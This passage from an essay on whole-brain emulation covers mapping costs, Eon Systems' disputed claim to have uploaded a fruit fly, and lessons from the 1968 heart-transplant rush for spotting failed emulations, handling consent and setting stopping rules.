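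The best-known whole-brain model is of the fruit fly. In 2024, the neuroscientist Philip Shiu and his colleagues represented each of its 140,000 neurons as a simple unit that adds up incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires when the charge passes a threshold. When they fed simulated sugar signals to the taste neurons, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies fairly well. But Schons points out that the team had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering with feeding, and that the model could not learn, fly or court a mate.

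Models of larger brains are much cruder. The 2024 run at Fudan University gave each of its 86 billion model neurons only about 600 connections, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. Using 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), it took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. Zanichelli and colleagues class such runs as feasibility tests. The runs show that a computer can handle that many model neurons, which is much easier than making the neurons behave like those of a particular person.

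The worm shows that a good map does not necessarily lead to a good emulation soon. Researchers published its first connectome in 1986, and 40 years later they can reproduce only some of its basic behaviour. Schons blames missing data, and says the worm is unusually hard to record because it twists and swings its head as it crawls. Schons may be right, but the missing data also mean that nobody has yet tested the whole procedure on even the simplest of these animals.

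### What a human emulation would cost

The estimated cost of mapping a mouse brain has fallen quickly. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and that paying people to correct the computer's mistakes would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since released software that cuts the correction work by a factor of about 80, which would lower that cost to between $90 million and $260 million. Schons now expects the first complete mouse map to cost a few hundred million dollars in total.

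Schons multiplies by 1,000 to estimate the cost of a human map, which comes to about $100 billion for the first and tens of billions for each one after that. But he also estimates that the first human emulation would cost tens of billions in total, by the late 2040s. These figures conflict, because an emulation needs a map first. The $100 billion is based on today's prices for microscopes and storage, so the lower figure probably depends on those prices falling. Schons says his estimate for the emulation could easily be ten times too low and 20 to 50 years too early.

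The images of one human brain would occupy 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or at least two trillion gigabytes, before compression. Running the finished model would take about 20,000 GPUs, even with simple neurons, and it would still be slow because the chips would spend most of their time moving data. The Allen Institute expects the work to need something like an entire data centre and an unprecedented financial commitment.

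At $10 billion, a human brain emulation would cost 500,000 times the $20,000 that surgeons expected a heart transplant to cost in 1967, or tens of thousands of times as much after adjusting for inflation. Hundreds of hospitals could have paid for a transplant, but at present only governments and a few very rich companies or individuals could pay for an emulation.

### The groups at work

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and perhaps 5,000 if we include people in overlapping fields. Most of them are building maps or tools and have no announced plan to emulate a person:

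- Google Research works with the Janelia Research Campus, Harvard and others on maps of fly, fish and mouse brains. Its stated aims are to understand how brains work and to help treat disease.
- The US National Institutes of Health runs a programme to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and to be equipped for a complete mouse map by 2033.
- The Allen Institute helped to map the cubic millimetre of mouse brain. It wants models on which scientists could run experiments and test drugs.
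- E11 Bio, a non-profit research organization, gives each neuron its own combination of coloured protein labels, so that software can tell neighbouring neurons apart. It hopes to make whole mouse maps affordable.
- The Carboncopies Foundation, another non-profit, works on how to test whether an emulation is accurate.

Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, is far more ambitious. On its home page, *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, the company invites visitors to follow it "as we emulate the first human brain". A job advertisement from August 2025, *Neuroscience Functional Recording Lead*, describes a mission for the next decade that starts with a digital twin of a mouse.

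Eon raised $3.5 million in its first round of funding and aimed to emulate a complete mouse brain within two years, according to Untapped Ventures, one of its investors. Schons, who wrote the 2025 survey of the field with co-authors including Eon's Shiu, thinks a convincing mouse emulation would arrive in the 2030s and cost about $1 billion, almost 300 times what Eon raised in that round. Untapped Ventures also told its readers that researchers had recently completed a map of a mouse brain with some 75 million neurons, when they had mapped about 0.2% of one. If investors misunderstand the field this badly, they may keep funding it even without real progress.

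### Eon's fruit fly

In early March 2026, Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video of a virtual fly walking to some food, stopping to clean itself, and eating. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quoted his claim that this was the "world’s first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". On 8 March, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, went further in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), calling the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy".

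Two days later the company explained how the fly worked, in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Its engineers had joined Shiu's brain model to a virtual fly body that other researchers had published, and the two run in a loop:

1. When the virtual fly touches sugar, or simulated dust lands on it, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
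3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into instructions such as walk, turn, groom or feed.
4. Separate software, already trained to imitate real flies, moves the body. This changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

The post openly described the weaknesses. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands to the body, and Eon used only a handful. The team chose by hand how strongly each one affected the movements. The model of the visual system was "somewhat decorative", because it had little effect on what the simulated fly did. Andregg had already admitted that the simulated fly could not form long-term memories.

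The main objection was that the brain model contributed very little to the behavior in the video. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command to walk into coordinated steps, and Eon's system left all of them out. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an article on the forum LessWrong, argues that the video would have looked much the same if a script with three rules had replaced the brain model: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the software controlling the body can turn even a badly timed signal into a normal step, which hides errors in the brain model.

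Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a similar point with an experiment. In *The digital sphinx*, she and her team connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body. They trained another network to translate the model's neural activity into leg movements, and the fly walked. A worm has no legs, so realistic walking is not by itself evidence that the brain model is right.

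Her experiment also has limits. The worm's neurons produce a rhythm for crawling, and one reviewer suggested that the trained network might have used that rhythm for walking. Another wanted the team to try a random network in place of the worm's. Her system also differs from Eon's, because Eon says it set the link between brain and body by hand. The experiment therefore undermines walking as proof of an upload, but it does not show how much Eon's brain model contributed.

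Eon showed that a simplified model of a fly's brain can choose between a few ready-made behaviours in a virtual world, and keep doing so as its own movements change what it senses. It did not show that a fly's wiring was necessary for this, or that the virtual fly would behave like a real one in a new situation. Nobody outside the company could check the 91% figure, because neither Andregg's announcement nor the technical post explains how Eon measured it.

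Shiu partly agreed with the critics. In *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, he told The Transmitter that this was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. He also said the company had partly intended to present something exciting that was no longer science fiction. The LessWrong article expresses sympathy for the motive, because a start-up needs investors and bold headlines attract them. It estimates that a few hundred neuroscientists would have read the careful explanation, while the claim of an upload reached millions.

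In this small case, being first mattered enough for a company to announce success before anyone could check it. The heart surgeons also became famous before their results were clear, but everyone could agree that Barnard had transplanted a heart. Experts disputed whether Eon had achieved the first it claimed with the fly.

The case also shows how quickly others can enter when the parts are public. Eon used a published map, brain model and body. Brunton told The Transmitter that "lots of people have had this idea" and that she had reviewed several grant applications for similar projects. Her team built its worm-driven fly in about three months. Modelling a fly's brain already resembles heart surgery in 1967, in that the method is published and many people are able to try it.

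### Reasons to expect a rush

The strongest reason to expect a rush at human scale is that software is easy to copy. A second group that obtained the files of a working human emulation could skip the scanning and would need only the computers to run it. In 1968, by contrast, a surgeon in São Paulo still needed a donor heart and a trained team after a transplant had succeeded in Cape Town.

Schons's figures suggest the saving would be large. A model of a human brain with simple neurons would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, about a millionth of the space the original images take up. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer two petabytes in about two days. If GPUs cost $30,000 each, 20,000 of them would cost $600 million, well under a hundredth of Schons's price for the first map. A group could also rent the GPUs.

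This assumes that the first group shares its files or loses control of them. Researchers have made the fly maps public, but a company that had spent billions on a human emulation would have good reason to keep it secret. The person whose brain it copied might also object to strangers having their memories. Even if nobody else got the files, the first group could make thousands of attempts by running as many copies as its computers allowed. In contrast, each heart transplant needed another patient and donor, so the number of attempts depended on how many teams took part.

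Volunteers would probably come forward. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) describes a plan to transplant a living man's head onto a donor's body. About ten years ago, the Italian surgeon Sergio Canavero said he had found a volunteer, a computer programmer with a degenerative muscle disease, but the man later withdrew. Volunteering for a brain scan would be easier in one respect, because technicians could scan the brain after the person had died of something else.

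But Schons expects the first human models to combine data from many people without preserving anyone's memories or personality. Such a model would not emulate one particular brain, and it would offer a dying volunteer no hope of survival. Volunteers would also be easier to replace.

Commercial rivalry could add to the pressure. Andregg argues that superintelligent AI is coming and that people will need to become fast, editable software to keep up with it. Anyone who believes this has a reason to hurry, much as a surgeon did when a patient had only weeks to live, and investors who believe it have a reason to fund the work before the science is ready. More speculatively, national rivalry could also play a part. Many surgeons in 1968 were the first in their country to transplant a heart, and a government might want its own emulation for similar prestige, but so far the research groups mostly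 publish their brain maps for everyone to use.

Official controls are unlikely to slow a rush much at first. Nobody had to approve Eon's fly emulation or its announcement. The Carboncopies Foundation wants groups to publish such claims in scientific journals with code that others can check, but it has no more power to require this than the Board on Medicine had over heart transplants in 1968. Eon is writing its own framework for judging how faithful an emulation is, and has said it will ask others for comments. Work on human brains would face more rules, especially on using brain tissue and putting electrodes into living people. Funders would probably have the most power to refuse such work, as they did with heart transplants in Britain after 1973.

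### Reasons to doubt it

A rush requires many groups that can act soon after the first success, and those groups do not exist for human brain emulation. The surgeons who followed Barnard had already spent years operating on hearts. If everyone who now works directly on emulation were split into 50 teams, each team would have fewer than ten people, and it would need experts in preserving tissue, microscopy, tracing neurons, recording activity and writing models.

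AI might replace some of these people, as it has already replaced much of the work of correcting maps. Schons doubts that it would speed up everything equally. The work has dozens of interdependent steps, many of them involve handling tissue, and some skills take years of practice. Chemical reactions also can't be rushed. A surgeon could copy Barnard in an afternoon once a donor arrived, but a group starting a new human scan would probably need years, and in that time it could learn whether the first emulation had really worked.

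Other groups may also be unsure whether the first human emulation succeeded, and so whether to copy it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field has no standard way to evaluate an emulation, and that nobody knows which biological details an emulation must include. The Carboncopies Foundation would check whether an emulation reproduces activity inside the brain, such as the pattern that tracks which way a fly is facing. But researchers cannot record most of a human brain's neurons, so they would have little to compare a human emulation with. If experts still disagreed after a year about whether the emulation had worked, a cautious funder might not pay for another.

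This uncertainty might not deter every group. Zerbini began preparing the day after Barnard's first operation, before anyone could know whether the patient would survive. A convincing video of a talking emulation might similarly prompt other groups to start, even if neuroscientists doubted it. The cost would still limit how many groups could respond.

How many groups enter therefore depends heavily on which problem researchers solve last. Suppose they learn how to turn a map into an accurate model by studying flies, fish and mice, and the human map is the last obstacle. The first group to pay for one would then succeed with few competitors close behind, unless its files leaked. Now suppose human maps become cheap first, and several governments and companies have them, along with enough computers, before anyone knows how to set the strengths of the connections. Once one group published a method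 that worked, the others could try it within months, like the open-heart units of 1967.

Current trends point slightly towards the second case, since mapping is quickly getting cheaper while recording a whole mammal brain remains out of reach. Nobody is likely to spend $100 billion on a human map without knowing how to use it, so the price would have to fall far first. If it fell to $1 billion, Schons's target for making the project affordable, perhaps dozens of governments and companies could pay. If it stayed in the tens of billions, a few groups would probably race each other, and there would be a rush only if one of them released its emulation.

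## Whether failed emulations would be noticed and the attempts stopped

Most surgeons who joined the rush of 1968 stopped because they could see that transplant patients were dying. Groups trying to emulate a human brain could react the same way only if they knew when an attempt had failed, and a failed emulation would be much harder to notice than a death.

In 1968, failed heart transplants became public almost at once. On 9 July, a team in Bratislava led by Karol Šiška performed the first heart transplant in Eastern Europe. The patient, Helena Horvathova, soon died of bleeding. Glyantsev (2021), in an earlier part of *Phenomenon of Demikhov*, recounts that the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reported the operation that evening and her death the next day. Another American newspaper added that seven of the 24 earlier recipients were alive. Newspaper readers could therefore keep count of the deaths,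 even when an operation took place behind the Iron Curtain. By December, according to Time, the press was reporting another death almost daily.

Doctors did keep some secrets. In August 1969, when Father Boulogne in Paris had become the longest-living recipient, his doctors would not reveal which drugs he was taking or at what doses, Time reported. But they could not have hidden his death for long, and any surgeon would have had to accept it as a bad outcome.

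### How an emulation could fail

Some failures would be obvious. The model neurons might fall silent, or all fire together as in an epileptic seizure, or the emulation might produce only gibberish. An emulation that partly worked would be harder to judge.

Linssen and Koene (2025) describe several ways a failed emulation could go unnoticed in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*. For example, software that traces neurons can miss some of the connections between them. If those connections store memories, as neuroscientists generally think, the emulation could wake with amnesia. It might not know what it had forgotten, and if the scan had destroyed the brain, nobody could ask the original person.

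Saving money could also damage an emulation. A computer simulates a brain in tiny time steps, working out the state of every neuron at each one. If the steps are too long, neurons fire in sync when they should not. Halving the length of the steps roughly doubles the computing, so a group short of money has a reason to keep them long. Linssen and Koene warn that cheap emulations might be prone to mental disorders, including some that do not occur in nature.

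An emulation might also be in distress but unable to say so, like a paralysed patient who is awake during surgery. Even if it could speak, its words might not be reliable, because an error that changed how it felt could also change how it described its feelings. Extra software could also hide faults. Eon's body-control software could do this with its virtual fly, and a language model that turned a human emulation's muddled activity into fluent sentences would do the same.

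The group running the emulation would also have a lot of control over who found out about failures. Nurses and usually relatives saw how a heart patient was doing, and a death certificate recorded the patient's death. An emulation might run on a company's own computers with only its engineers watching. If it panicked, they could stop it, change a setting and start again from the same scan. They might do this 200 times and publish only the successful 201st run. They might think of the first 200 runs as debugging.

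### What tests could detect

Linssen and Koene define fidelity as how closely an emulation corresponds to the person it came from. They propose measuring it with a large set of tests, of roughly three kinds:

- Tests of the network look at how often neurons fire, which ones fire together, and how the whole network responds to a stimulus.
- Tests of general abilities include many that psychologists already use. In one memory test, a person watches a series of letters and says when the current letter matches the one a fixed number of steps back. Another measures how well someone changes strategy when the feedback changes.
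- Personal tests check whether the emulation has the original person's memories and professional skills.

The emulation should match the person, so a higher test score is not necessarily better. If the person had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too. Somebody would therefore have to test the person thoroughly before death. Even then, recordings from the living brain would cover only a small part of the network.

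Researchers have not agreed on which tests to use or what score would be good enough. They also generally cannot tell what a pattern of neural firing means, so they might find a mismatch and not know whether it mattered. Waking up as software would be such a drastic change that it might alter a person's wishes and personality even if the copy were perfect, so Linssen and Koene suggest testing straight after the upload, before such changes build up. They call even a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient".

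A pass would also mean less if developers had tuned their model to that test. Linssen and Koene expect developers to adjust a model until it reaches the highest fidelity their resources allow, so an outside examiner would have to keep some tests secret. More importantly, the tests measure resemblance, not well-being. Someone in severe pain can still remember a list of letters, and an emulation might pass most of the tests while suffering.

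Linssen and Koene both work at the Carboncopies Foundation, which also wants to test the methods for building emulations. In its December newsletter, Carboncopies (2025) describes a planned contest. The foundation would generate artificial brains whose workings it knows completely, give researchers the kind of data a scan would produce, and compare their reconstructions with the originals. This could expose bad methods before anyone used them on a person, but a method that worked on an artificial brain could still miss something that matters in a real one. According to the newsletter, nobody yet has a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons.

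### Whether one can consent for the other

Washkansky took the risk of a transplant himself and would have benefited if it had gone well. With an emulation, one person agrees to the scan and the emulation lives with the result. How much that consent counts depends heavily on whether the two are the same person.

Linssen and Koene assume that the emulation keeps the person's identity and memories, and would experience its life as continuing from before the scan. Consent then works much as it does in surgery, where people accept risks on behalf of their future selves. They acknowledge that philosophers dispute the assumption about identity, but do not take up the argument.

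Copying is the main difficulty for their view. Suppose a company starts two emulations from one scan, and one is in pain while the other is comfortable. They are clearly two subjects, and it is hard to see how both could be the person who signed the consent form. If each is somebody new, the person scanned has agreed to a risk for someone else, and people are not usually allowed to volunteer others for dangerous experiments.

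An intermediate position is that the earlier consent is good evidence of what a good emulation would accept, even if it does not count as the emulation's own consent. A good emulation would remember agreeing to the scan and would share the values that led to the decision. But it could still change its mind on waking. The earlier consent would be the poorest guide for badly damaged emulations, who might share neither the memories nor the values and would most need protection.

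Volunteers could leave instructions, as some patients do about life support, saying which kinds of damage should end a run, how soon someone should ask the emulation whether it wants to go on, and who should decide if it cannot answer. Linssen and Koene discuss a suffering emulation that asks its operator to stop the program and destroy the backups, and compare this to euthanasia. They expect operators to differ on whether to comply, and the law might forbid them to. If the first human models combine data from many people, as Schons expects, no single volunteer could leave such instructions.

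Anders Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) compares destructively scanning a living volunteer's brain to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of survival. Scanning after a natural death avoids this problem and weakens the best argument for hurrying. Heart patients in 1968 had weeks to live, so nearly all of them would have died during a year's delay. But someone whose preserved brain or finished scan is safely stored loses very little if researchers wait ten years for a better method.

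### Whether there is anyone to harm

All this assumes that an emulation can be harmed. Linssen and Koene find no agreement on its moral status, or on which mental capacity would confer that status. Candidates include consciousness, self-awareness, and an understanding of oneself as continuing to exist over time.

Sandberg suggests assuming, as a precaution, that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original brain, and treating it accordingly. Carboncopies also worries about the opposite possibility, that an emulation meant as a medical treatment might behave exactly like the patient but experience nothing. The patient's family would think the treatment had worked, even though the patient was gone.

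Tests of behaviour cannot show whether emulations have experiences. If they have none, the 200 deleted runs harmed nobody, but a volunteer who hoped to survive as an emulation was badly misled. If they do have experiences, the company treated 200 patients and all of them died. Sandberg's rule seems sensible for deciding how to run an emulation, because some precautions are easy. Engineers can keep the first runs short, and they can pause and save a distressed emulation instead of deleting it. Volunteers should not take the rule as evidence that they will survive.

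### A stopping rule for 1968

A stopping rule is a decision made in advance about which results will lead everyone to pause. The transplant teams of 1968 had no shared rule, but their results show how one might have worked.

A single team could learn very little from its own patients, because the average team treated only about three. If half of all recipients live for a month, a team with three patients still has a one in eight chance of losing all of them within a month. To learn more, the teams would have had to pool their results.

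*50 Years of Heart Transplantation* (2018), a review by a pioneer of the Swiss transplant programme, reports that only three of 19 patients in the early worldwide experience survived for 30 days. If these were the first 19 patients, three looks slightly too low. Four patients lived longer than that: Blaiberg, Father Boulogne, Ross's first patient, and the patient of Cooley's who kept his first new heart for 202 days. All four had surgery by 12 May, when the world total was probably still below 19.

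Suppose the teams had agreed beforehand that they expected half their patients to live for 30 days. Each patient then has an even chance, so every possible pattern of survival and death among 19 patients is equally likely. There are 2^19, or 524,288, such patterns. One has no survivors, 19 have one survivor, 171 have two and 969 have three. The chance of three survivors or fewer is therefore:

(1 + 19 + 171 + 969) / 524,288 = 1,160 / 524,288 ≈ 0.2%

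Another 3,876 patterns have exactly four survivors. If four survived, the chance of a result that bad or worse is 5,036 / 524,288, or about 1%. With either number, the teams would have had good reason to think their expectation was wrong.

The teams' expectations matter. If candidates without a transplant lived for 30 days on average and died at a constant rate, about 37% would have been alive after 30 days. If the true figure for transplant patients had also been 37%, the chance of four or fewer survivors would have been a little over one in ten. The early results therefore showed fairly clearly that the operation worked less well than an optimist had hoped, but they didn't show that patients would have lived longer without it. Teams that chose their expectation only after seeing the results could have picked one that let them continue.

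The rule would have been slow to take effect. During the lull from February to late April, the total stood at six transplants, and only Blaiberg had lived for a month. If each patient had an even chance of living that long, there would be an 11% chance (7/64) of one survivor or none, which is weak grounds for a worldwide pause. Surgeons had performed 24 transplants by 2 July, so the 30-day results of the first 19 were complete by 1 August at the latest. At the pace of May and June, surgeons would have performed a little over 30 by then. A pause that day would still have come before about 70 of the operations of 1968.

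But some of those patients did well. All ten of the 1968 patients who lived for two years had their surgery after 23 August. A pause would also have applied to Barnard, and *The first human heart transplant and further advances in cardiac transplantation* reports that four of his hospital's first ten patients lived for more than a year. A permanent stop would have been a mistake. It would have made more sense to pause long enough to compare cases and then let a few teams start again. Thirteen teams met in Cape Town that July and could have agreed on something like this.

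### What emulation groups could count

Emulation groups would need an outcome that outsiders could check as easily as a transplant patient's survival. They could record whether each run lasted as long as planned or ended early for any reason, which wouldn't require a theory of consciousness. This would work only if groups registered each run before starting it, because otherwise they could leave out runs that went badly.

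Groups could also record other outcomes, such as seizure-like activity, failed tests, or a request to stop. Linssen and Koene point out that an operator could observe an emulation's whole brain and might be able to decode its thoughts and experiences. They see this as a threat to privacy, but it could also alert researchers to distress. Researchers could train a detector on brain recordings from living people in pain and run it alongside the emulation, though it might miss forms of distress that no living brain produces.

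The calculation for 1968 treated patients as independent, but copies of the same scan would not be. If 1,000 runs start from one scan and all fail because of the same programming error, they are evidence of only one fault, even though they may have harmed many subjects. A rule for judging the method would therefore have to count separate scans and software versions, while a rule for limiting harm would have to count every run and how much time passed for the emulation.

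Time in an emulation could differ greatly from clock time. Linssen and Koene note that a fast enough computer could run an emulation at many times normal speed, so it might live through months of distress over a weekend. The first emulations would probably be slow instead. The Fudan model ran about 120 times slower than real time. At that speed, a 30-day result would take almost ten years, so a useful rule would have to rely on the first simulated minutes or hours. One simulated hour would take five days, long enough for a committee to look at the results before letting the run continue.

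### Who could refuse

Surgeons in 1969 depended on cardiologists, donors' families and hospitals for each new operation, and a shortage of hearts limited how many they could do each month. An emulation group would need outside help mostly at the beginning, when doctors could refuse to test and record volunteers, and the organisations that preserve brains could refuse to supply brains. Once the group had one good scan, it could start as many runs as it could pay for. A shortage of brains would limit only the number of different people it could emulate.

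A university's ethics committee is the nearest equivalent to a hospital board. Such committees usually review research on living people, and it is unclear whether they would count an emulation as a living person. A private company might not have a committee at all. The rule that Wangensteen described to the Senate in 1968 covered only researchers with government money, and oversight of emulation could have the same gap.

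Withholding money would probably be the best way to stop the attempts, because someone would have to keep paying for the computers or renting them out. Investors might stop paying if an emulation was useless, but they would have less reason to stop if it was useful and distressed. A government or charity could fund emulations on the condition that every run was registered, much as Medicare offered to pay for transplants in return for data.

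The groups themselves would also find it harder to stop. Most transplant teams could return to ordinary heart surgery, but a start-up that exists to emulate a human brain would have no other work to return to. Google or the Allen Institute, which map brains for other reasons, could give up a failed emulation much more easily.

### Safeguards proposed so far

In December 2025, Carboncopies was still developing an ethics framework meant to cover researchers' responsibilities over time, informed consent, fair access for patients, and the technology's possible outcomes. The foundation says it started early because AI developers often considered ethics only after releasing their systems. That is a sensible reason, but Carboncopies exists to promote emulation and has no power to stop anyone who ignores its advice.

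Linssen and Koene also suggest legal protections. They want a recommended minimum set of tests and raise the possibility of a legal minimum for fidelity. An operator could be liable if an emulation had defects from the start or was damaged by running at low fidelity. The emulated person might own the hardware that runs the emulation, as people own their bodies. Rules could also cover backups and defence against hackers, who might torture an emulation to extract a ransom.

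These ideas suit a settled industry better than a first experiment. The first human emulations would probably fall below any reasonable minimum for fidelity, just as Stanford in the 1970s would have failed Medicare's later rule on survival. But a group has to run its emulation to learn how good it is. A more practical rule for research would limit how long an emulation may run before outsiders examine it, and allow longer runs only after good results.

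Liability has a different weakness. It works only if somebody finds out about the harm and can sue. Bruce Tucker's family learned from an undertaker that surgeons had taken his heart. If a company deleted an emulation, nobody outside the company might find out. Each emulation would need an outside representative with access to its records and the right to demand a pause.

Another safeguard could come from research on memory. Carboncopies helps run a competition with a $100,000 prize for the first team to read a substantial memory from only a map of a brain's connections. If a team succeeds, a group could compare a few memories in a new map with what the person had described before death. A mismatch would reveal some scanning errors before anyone switched the emulation on.

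### What to watch for

Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, so groups may show how they handle failure long before they attempt a human. These observations would suggest that they are behaving like the surgeons of 1969:

- Groups publish failed runs as well as successful ones, and the totals agree with records that outsiders hold.
- Independent researchers can examine a disputed emulation and reach the same verdict.
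- Groups cut back after failures at other laboratories as well as their own.
- Funders ask for results from all runs before paying for more.

Other observations would suggest that a similar halt is not coming. Companies might release only videos of their best runs, or change their definition of success after a poor result. A year after an announcement, experts might still disagree about whether the emulation had worked. The clearest warning would be a steady rise in the number of runs while most emulations kept failing tests their makers had chosen in advance.

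Eon's fly is mixed early evidence on whether failed emulations would be noticed. Critics found its weaknesses quickly, but only because the company chose to explain how the system worked.
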